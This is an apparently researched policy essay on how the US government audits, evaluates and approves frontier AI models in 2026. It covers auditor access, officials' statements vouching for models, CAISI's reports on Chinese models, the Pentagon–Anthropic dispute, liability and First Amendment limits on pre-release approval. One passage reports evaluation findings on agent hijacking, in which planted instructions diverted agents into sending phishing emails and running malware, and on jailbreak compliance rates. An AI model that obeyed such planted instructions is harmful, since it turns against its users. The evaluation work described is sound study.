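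Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. The companies would still pay for the audits but could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. The government would have to do more than the Accord requires, but much less than if it ran its own tests.

### What the auditor sees

The published text promises an independent assessment but does not specify what access the auditor gets. An auditor who reads the company's documents and interviews its staff can confirm that a monitoring system exists. To find out whether it works, the auditor would have to try to evade it, which requires access to the model and the monitoring tools, and preferably to a version of the model without safeguards.

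UK AISI already gets some models in that form. A private auditor with less access would probably find less, and its report might be more favourable as a result. "Employee-like access", the Australian parliamentary committee's phrase, would be more useful because an auditor working inside the company could watch how staff respond to alarms when nobody has prepared for a visit.

Private auditors will lack the NSA's secret knowledge of attack methods, which the agency is unlikely to share with several private firms. An audit could therefore supplement official testing for the most dangerous cyber capabilities, but not replace it. A private firm may be better than an intelligence agency at checking whether a company follows its own procedures, because that takes patience and access more than secret knowledge.

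### After a bad report

Under the Accord, a bad report goes to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes the problem. The text sets no deadline and does not require the company to postpone a launch, tell the government or publish the report. A board could let a launch go ahead while engineers worked on the problem. If the auditor resigned in protest, a confidentiality agreement might stop it from explaining why.

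A public company has to file its audit opinion, so investors find out if accountants refuse to approve its accounts. This gives the company a strong reason to fix the problem first. AI companies could create a similar incentive by publishing the auditor's conclusions with each new model, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Zuckerberg said the Accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology, but the public has little reason to be more confident because of a report that only directors read.

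State law may give the promises some force that the Accord lacks. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which must cover how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company committed in its framework to fixing the serious faults its auditor found before releasing a model, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if the company released the model without fixing them. The company would have chosen this condition itself, and could later weaken it by publishing a revised framework and its reasons for the change.

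## When officials announce or vouch for a model

Under the White House Accord, an auditor reports to a company's directors, who can keep the findings private. Government officials can say publicly what they think of a model, and in 2026 American officials did this in ways that were easy to confuse. An official can report test results, warn of a danger, declare that the government has cleared a model, or promote it, and each kind of statement requires different evidence. To report that a model completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks, an official only needs to have run the test properly and counted the results, but clearing a model requires deciding how much danger the public should accept.

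The public may take any of these as an endorsement. Most people don't know what CAISI tests or whether it can stop a launch, so they may assume that a model passed if officials examined it and left it on sale. Even a warning can make a product more appealing, because a customer who hears that a model is alarmingly good at hacking will guess that it is also good at programming.

In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) points out that the June executive order's category "covered frontier model" is a risk label, not a seal of approval. She still expects the review to work as a credential when developers sell to federal agencies, since most agencies cannot assess a model's cyber abilities themselves. A buyer who hears that a model was reviewed does not learn what the reviewers found.

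### "Analyze and approve"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted two statements on X on 30 June 2026, when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes both. In one, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and announced that exporting them no longer required a licence. In the other, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

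Only the first post describes what the department legally did, and lifting an export control doesn't show whether Fable 5 gives sound medical advice or stays inside its sandbox. Lutnick may have chosen "approve" because it was a convenient word for a short post. But a reader who knows the word from medicines could reasonably conclude that the government had judged the whole product safe. Fox Business added that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, so the public didn't learn the reasons for the decision.

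The earlier warning was similarly muddled. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* described the 12 June order as the first known case of the government essentially telling a leading AI company that its models were not safe for the public. Many people probably understood it that way, but Lutnick's letter had not barred Americans from using the models. Within 18 days, the public had heard that Fable 5 was too dangerous for them and then that the government had approved it, although Commerce had formally decided neither.

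No named official announced anything about GPT-5.6. The source for Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* was anonymous, and so was the White House official who denied that there had been any clearance. About a week before that denial, Lutnick had used the word "approve" under his own name. His post was misleading, but Congress or a journalist could at least ask him what he meant, whereas they had no named official to ask about the clearance of GPT-5.6.

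### "Extraordinarily strong"

Developers can also turn official findings into endorsements. Anthropic did so when it reported that CAISI's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The phrase is Anthropic's summary and doesn't include how long the researchers tested, what they compared the safeguards with or what they managed to get past. CyberScoop repeated Anthropic's claim that CAISI had stress-tested the new safeguards, but had no official report to check it against.

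OpenAI relied on the same kind of credential, though less heavily, when Sam Altman told the public that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, apparently without saying what the reviewers found. A developer can mislead people this way without lying, by quoting a favourable finding, leaving out the others, and relying on the government to keep quiet.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

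CAISI has published much more about Chinese companies' models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

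A company choosing a model for its customer service would want to know this. But the announcement also quoted Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* presented "adversary AI" as the report's own description. Lutnick was promoting American AI alongside the study's measurements, which gave readers abroad reason to discount both.

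CAISI (2026) took care in evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. It then combined the results using a method from school testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI converts the abilities into points, and a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better.

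On this scale V4 Pro resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests, because V4 Pro did worse on some that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that developers could not have trained on. The eight-month figure is also an average of five equally weighted fields. In mathematics V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every test, a gap that users would hardly notice, but on the cyber test it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%.

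CAISI has also published results that favour the Chinese companies, which is evidence that it does not publish only propaganda. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model only four months older. It also seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models (CAISI, 2026).

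Some of the tests concern politics, though. CAISI measured how often Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and found that it did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. China's filing tests also check political content, but with the opposite aim. CAISI's finding is useful to anyone who relies on the model for news, but it has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

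### The halt in June

On 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 went on sale, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the June order. CAISI was to continue testing internally. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and they gave the instruction amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days later, CAISI was the office best placed to explain whether the model's safeguards were adequate, but it reportedly no longer had permission to publish.

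CAISI resumed publishing on 17 July with its report on GLM-5.2, then published assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The White House has apparently not announced an end to the halt, which may have ended only for Chinese models. In late November, all the post-halt model assessments on NIST's list were of Chinese models.

The halt may have changed less than it first seemed. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, yet NIST's list appears to include no assessment of an individual American model since the joint tests with Britain in 2024. CAISI has ordinary reasons not to publish such assessments. American developers give it early access by agreement and might stop if it embarrassed them, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Still, the government now tells the public about the faults of foreign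 models and largely leaves American companies to report the faults of their own.

The office's duties create the same pressure. Under its new name, it is to evaluate American and "adversary" systems and help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The office can do both honestly, but readers abroad have to trust that it does.

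### Reasons to publish

The best recent example of a useful official report is also about a Chinese model. Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, an irreversible step, by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Defenders learned from it that K3 could take over a small, weakly defended network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying.

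The report also gave context for the company's claims. Moonshot had said that K3 beat every rival except Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on overall capability, according to The Business Times' *Chinese startup Moonshot’s powerful new AI model closes gap with US rivals*. On a test of writing exploits for the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2% (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In 41 tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot's claim and these results can both be true, because hacking is only one part of overall capability.

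Readers could easily misread even this careful report, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards turned off. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, not how much help a member of the public can get from them. An ordinary criminal might get more help from K3, which answers such requests, than from a stronger American model whose classifiers block them.

Private warnings sometimes come before official ones. Private security firms had evaluated GLM-5.2 by 25 June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI finished its report on 8 July and published it on 17 July, about three weeks after the firms' evaluations. But private firms rarely get versions of the leading American models without safeguards, so officials can make comparisons that outsiders cannot.

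In his June letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd also wrote that publishing findings helps other researchers build on the work (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). His argument for warning businesses against insecure Chinese models applies equally to American ones, since a hospital choosing between Claude and ChatGPT needs to know which is easier to hijack.

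### Credit, share prices and blame

An official who publicly approves a model gains a stake in its success. If Fable 5 had shown a serious flaw in July, Lutnick would have had to withdraw a product he had just presented as a gain for American leadership. He could still have done so, but he would have had a reason to wait for more evidence than he required on 12 June.

Official statements could also move share prices. When Moonshot released K3, shares in its rivals Z.ai and MiniMax fell 30% and 16%, amid a wider sell-off of Asian technology stocks. CAISI published its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the same day, but the time difference makes it unlikely to have contributed to the fall. A government finding that a listed company's main model was unsafe could plausibly affect its shares as much as a rival's product launch. Anyone who knew of such a finding early could profit from it, which makes leaks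 like the one about GPT-5.6 more serious than a communication lapse.

A government that vouches for an AI model also risks its reputation if the model does harm, and it gives the developer someone else to blame. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a similar risk when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people in all. The day after the second crash, in March 2019, the FAA told regulators abroad that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. It grounded the fleet two days later, and European regulators then insisted on their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

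These objections apply mostly to clearing or promoting a model. A test report that states its limits implies much less than clearance does, and earns a politician little credit. Bad test results could still move share prices, but officials can manage that by controlling when they publish. The government therefore has good reason to publish results and warnings, and to avoid calling a model approved unless a law gives it the job of approving models.

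### Borrowing rules from other fields

The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for stated uses and publishes its reviewers' reasoning for most new drugs. Officials who review AI models could easily publish their reasoning too, but approving a model for stated uses would be harder because people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Officials could instead name the danger they examined. Others could check a statement such as "We tested this model for help with cyberattacks," and readers would see that the test did not cover other dangers.

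Medical devices are a closer match. Many are sold in the United States after a lighter process called clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under federal rules, a maker that then creates the impression that the device has official approval is misbranding it. A similar rule would let Anthropic say that CAISI had tested Fable 5, but not imply that the government had found it safe.

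Governments could borrow a practice from aviation, where regulators certify a particular design and must approve major changes to it. An official statement about a model should likewise name the version tested. Models change far more often than aircraft, so the statement should probably also have an expiry date.

The Commerce Department publishes GDP figures at a scheduled time, and officials outside the statistical agency have to wait before commenting on them in public. If CAISI's reports came out the same way, traders would all see them at once, and readers could look at the results before hearing from the commerce secretary. Federal ethics rules generally forbid officials to use their position to endorse a product, but there is an exception for promotion that a statute authorises, and Commerce exists partly to promote American business.

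Tillipman proposes publishing a common testing method and keeping only the threat details in classified annexes. She compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, whose security requirements are public. A buyer can look up what a FedRAMP authorisation covers, but not what the review of a frontier model covers.

CAISI could adopt some of these rules without a new law. Its testing agreements could let a developer quote CAISI's findings only if it can publish a summary of them, including the unfavourable ones. A developer that refused this term could not mention the findings when selling its model.

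## What official involvement costs and gains a developer

A favorable government finding is most useful to a developer when it is selling to the government. The leading American developers all want federal contracts, so officials can influence them by deciding what to buy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example of what a developer can lose, although it began over contract terms rather than a model release.

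### From voluntary review to contract term

Tillipman argues that federal purchasing can create the licensing requirement that the June executive order disclaims, because the government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and decides who may compete.

Congress could put the requirement into purchasing law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. It doesn't regulate sales to anyone else, but suppliers found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to keep separate federal and commercial versions. Other large buyers also began asking for the same paperwork.

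The president could also act without Congress by issuing an executive order, which the Office of Management and Budget turns into guidance and agencies then write into their contracts. This happened with Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". The Department of Energy treats compliance with the order's principles as material to winning a contract and getting paid, and it can end the contract of a supplier that breaks them. In a memorandum issued within days of the June order, the president directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of acting against the memorandum's AI policies.

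The least visible way for a government to push developers toward review is through a single purchase. An agency might reject any bid whose model had not been reviewed, or it might just give reviewed models a better score. Tillipman thinks the better score is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. The scoring advantage can later become a minimum requirement.

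Her main precedent is FedRAMP. It began in 2011 as guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services and quickly became, in practice, a requirement for selling to them. Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors similarly grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information. Contractors lobbied against it and got it narrowed and delayed, but few of them gave up defence work to avoid it.

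These terms can reach a developer that has never signed a federal contract. Suppose a software company sells an agency an application built on someone else's model and certifies that it meets the contract's terms. If the certification is false because of something its suppliers did, the company may face a claim under the False Claims Act, which can cost it three times the government's losses. To protect itself, it will ask the developer to accept terms on matters such as incident reporting, audits and the use of government data. The Energy Department's clause applies directly to subcontractors at every level.

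Tillipman wrote in June, before the review framework existed, and her examples concern other subjects. They are good evidence that agencies could make the review a contract term, but not that they have done so. They also leave the timing uncertain, since FedRAMP took eleven years to go from guidance to statute, while the "woke AI" order reached Energy Department contracts in less than a year.

### The ultimatum and the ban

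American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and thought existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI made possible.

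According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though the second treated it as essential.

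Dario Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, was still negotiating by email that morning and told Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

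Some agencies blocked Claude within hours of Trump's order. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

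These are the company's own estimates, and the restrictions were in full force for only about a month. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen, which suggests investors were less alarmed than customers. Judge Rita Lin attributed the company's continued success to her preliminary injunction of 26 March, which suspended the restrictions.

### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished it for publicly criticising them, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had misused a statute about sabotage by "an adversary". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors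 from all dealings with Anthropic, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more cautious. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation 2–1.

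The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

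The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Lin's decision was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

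Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That concern is reasonable and would be a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to defence.

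The majority's reading could also cause trouble for developers that cooperate with a release review. Anthropic added a stricter safety classifier to Fable 5 while negotiating with the Commerce Department, and a classifier restricts what a model will do. If nearly any built-in restriction can meet the statute's definition, a developer that adds one to satisfy the Commerce Department could give the Pentagon an argument for excluding its product. The Pentagon would still have to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is available, so it is unlikely to exclude a product over an ordinary safeguard. But the developer would be relying more on the defence secretary's judgement than on the wording of the law.

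### What other developers could infer

Tillipman writes that before the June order, every other frontier developer had seen the consequences of defying the government. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the Pentagon's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

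However, the claim that a developer would be punished for declining a release review is only an inference. Anthropic had refused terms for a product the government was buying, not a release review. OpenAI cooperated when officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6, so that case doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused.

Lin's findings support the narrower lesson that disagreeing in public is more dangerous than disagreeing in private. The private negotiations had stayed respectful for months, and Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement. The government says it would have done the same without the publicity, and the appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. But a developer may keep quiet about a dispute with its reviewers even if it isn't certain that Lin is right. The public would then lose one of its few sources of information about these reviews, because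 American officials publish so little about them.

A strong model also appears to give a developer some bargaining power that a developer with an ordinary model could not count on. Within weeks of Trump's ban, while Lin's injunction was in force, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Claude Mythos Preview with Amodei, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it.

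### Customers and investors after June

The June export order affected far more customers than the Pentagon's ban because Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The best evidence of the commercial effect is Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company mentioned both episodes there, said something similar could happen again, and warned of "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and investors regardless of the outcome.

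Anthropic made the filing public in late October. The company said its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, visa decisions affecting its staff and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, according to a Politico report relayed by Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

These warnings describe possible harm and do not report any measured loss. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely tell investors that policy changes could hurt them. They do so partly because shareholders can sue over a risk that a company hid. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk factors, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The passage on the export order is less routine, since few companies have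 had to tell investors that the government caused their main product to go offline.

The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the order lowered the chance of Anthropic pricing its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to disclose an active order, and that questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission could then delay the sale. It did not expect weaker demand for the shares. The estimate is a forecaster's judgement, not evidence of what investors did. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls within three weeks.

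The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic lost that business because of the dispute of February and March. The June shutdown came without warning, which gave private and foreign customers a different reason to look for a second supplier. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, might well keep Claude and pay for a rival as a backup. Anthropic would then lose some of the bank's spending, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

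### When someone sues for damages

If a model harmed someone, a successful government review would probably give the developer only limited protection in court. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a company was careful, but not usually as a complete defence, because the rule may set only a minimum. The voluntary review of frontier models offers even less protection because the June order sets no safety standard for a model to meet.

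Some states give makers more protection when the federal government has approved their products. In Texas, for example, a maker can be presumed not liable if its product met mandatory federal safety standards or went through federal licensing or approval before sale. A developer would struggle to use that presumption, because the voluntary review is not a mandatory standard, a licensing process or an approval process.

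The type of federal review a medical device receives can affect whether patients can sue its maker under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's full approval of a device blocked state-law claims about its safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that had gone through only the lighter clearance process. Congress had barred states from adding to federal requirements for devices, and only full approval imposed requirements specific to the device. No federal statute sets a similar bar for frontier models. Developers might therefore get more protection from a mandatory approval law than from the present reviews, but people harmed by a model could lose their right to compensation.

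The government contractor defence is also a poor fit for a model sold to the public. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military helicopter case, a supplier can avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. OpenAI and Anthropic design their public models themselves, and the government does not specify a model's design by testing the finished product. A version for the Pentagon might qualify if officials had specified in detail which safeguards to remove. A contract that merely allowed "all lawful uses" would probably be too vague.

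Ignoring a government warning would weaken a developer's legal position. Someone suing for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a written warning from a government laboratory is strong evidence of that. Many states also allow punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a serious danger. The developer could reply that it investigated the warning and had good reasons to launch, for example because the testers had turned off safeguards that the public could not easily get past.

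A developer could try to avoid this risk by refusing to have its model tested, but courts generally expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know. Secrecy may be the more serious obstacle for an injured person, because the government can resist disclosing a classified finding. These predictions are based on cases about other products, and some courts may treat a hosted model as a service, to which different rules apply.

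### What a developer gets in return

The review can help a developer sell its models. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a platform where federal agencies test and adopt AI systems. The security tools that the June order makes available to hospitals and utilities may also include covered models, so a label that marks a model as dangerous could bring customers to its developer.

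Government security approvals did not protect Anthropic from the Pentagon. The company had passed an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude was authorised at FedRAMP's highest level. The agency that runs USAi still suspended all of Anthropic's models on that platform on the day of Trump's order.

Early notice of problems is a more dependable gain. A flaw that testers find before launch is usually cheaper to fix than one that forces a company to withdraw a product people already rely on. But the developer has to be ready to act on what the testers find, because their report could later be evidence against it.

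Access to the National Security Agency's classified threat information could be valuable too, but Tillipman notes that no company can demand to see the government's assessments. A new developer might also lack staff with the necessary clearances. If its vetting took as long as Anthropic's, it could release several models before officials could share any classified information with it.

Protection from sudden orders may be what developers want most from official involvement, but there is little evidence that they get it. Anthropic let officials test Fable 5's safeguards, and the model was still shut down for 18 days. OpenAI waited 13 days for clearance and faced no later restriction on GPT-5.6, but officials might not have restricted the model even if OpenAI hadn't waited. The two periods were similar in length, but a shutdown interrupts work customers are already doing, while a delay only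 makes them wait. A cautious developer could therefore reasonably accept the delay even if it thought a shutdown unlikely.

A small developer with no federal customers gains less from the credential and may be unable to get classified information. It could still face an export order, so its main reason to volunteer would be protection from such an order, which officials have not promised.

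## Whether American law allows mandatory approval before release

No American statute requires a developer to get government approval before releasing an AI model, and the president probably cannot impose such a rule on his own. Congress might be able to, but it would have to grant the power clearly, and courts would then ask whether the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment.

### Code, weights and answers

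The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, or whether a language model's answers are. The closest rulings come from lower courts in the 1990s and 2000, when people needed an export licence to post encryption programs online.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled 2–1 in *Bernstein* that requiring him to get a licence first violated his freedom of speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. People still often cite the opinion, but it is not binding because the court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed the rules before any rehearing.

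*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption code for a course on computers and the law. Another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but added that judges should consider what the code can do as well as what it communicates. An encryption program can scramble messages whether or not anyone reads its code, and the government may have good reasons to regulate that function.

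The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same concerns. But releasing a model can involve at least three things that courts might treat differently: the code used to train it, its weights and its answers. Alex Mark separates them in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) and thinks the training code is probably protected speech, since engineers write it in ordinary programming languages and discuss it with each other.

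He considers the case for protecting the weights weaker. Nobody discusses the billions of numbers individually, and they serve to instruct a machine. That makes them more like the object code that a computer runs, and the *Bernstein* panel declined to rule on object code. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, which is at least close to publishing a scientific result.

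A model's answers have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection, because they are text that people read. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so the senders did not need constitutional rights of their own. Corbin Barthold similarly argues in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* that answers are information the public has a right to receive. Mark takes a narrower view, doubting that courts will treat a model as a speaker but expecting them to protect a person who uses one to speak.

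In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. At an early stage of the case, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss it on First Amendment grounds. The case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

The form of release affects the legal argument. Releasing open weights most resembles ordinary publication, and a rule that delays it stops the developer from publishing the weights. A rule that delays a hosted model keeps its answers from users, but the weights stay on the developer's servers either way. The practical case for requiring approval is also strongest for open weights.

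Even if all three are speech, the government can still regulate them. *The Once and Future Fable 5* replies to the repeated claim that code is speech that "a lot of things that we regulate these days are speech". The legal question is then how strong a reason the government needs.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out a subject or an opinion, which means the law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A law that applies regardless of the message faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit. Mark argues that an approval system could involve both standards. A test of whether a model can take over a network concerns what the model does, but a rule against explaining how to make a pathogen restricts text by its subject.

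Mark's conclusion makes a stronger claim than his abstract. The abstract says the First Amendment "may provide some degree of protection" and does not rule out regulation. In the conclusion, he expects that a court would protect the development of language models or their answers, and he advises lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. The advice is sensible for anyone drafting a bill, though his publisher, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the subject is outside its expertise and calls the paper "a starting point for future work".

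### Prior restraint and the film censor

American courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a ban on speech imposed before the speech occurs. Punishment afterwards at least lets the public hear the speech and a jury judge it. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

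The government has blocked publication of dangerous technical knowledge at least once. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the ban. The case shows that a judge may accept a restraint when the danger is great enough, but that a restraint achieves little once someone else has the same information.

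A licensing system is a different kind of prior restraint, because it lets most speech through after a check. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the system lacked three safeguards:

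- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and any restraint before a court rules must be brief.
- A court must be able to reach a final decision promptly.
- The censor must go to court to stop the film and must prove that the law does not protect it.

The Court later indicated what time limits would be short enough. In 1971 it read a law on imported obscene material as requiring customs officers to start court proceedings within 14 days of a seizure, and requiring those proceedings to end within 60 days of starting.

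These safeguards apply when officials judge content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require the safeguards for large-event permits in public parks, because the city issued the permits without considering what anyone would say. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court check their decisions. An approval system for AI would therefore need some published standards even if courts treated it as content-neutral.

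### The safeguards applied to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Courts have not decided whether this doctrine covers the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June or the GPT-5.6 preview, but if it does, both would be hard to defend.

| Safeguard | Letter of 12 June | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed time | No known end date; controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days | No fixed end; the preview lasted 13 days |
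| Prompt court review | Commerce did not go to court; a customer sued after 11 days and got no ruling | No published decision for a court to review |
| Burden on the censor | Anthropic had to apply for a licence | OpenAI had to satisfy the reviewers |

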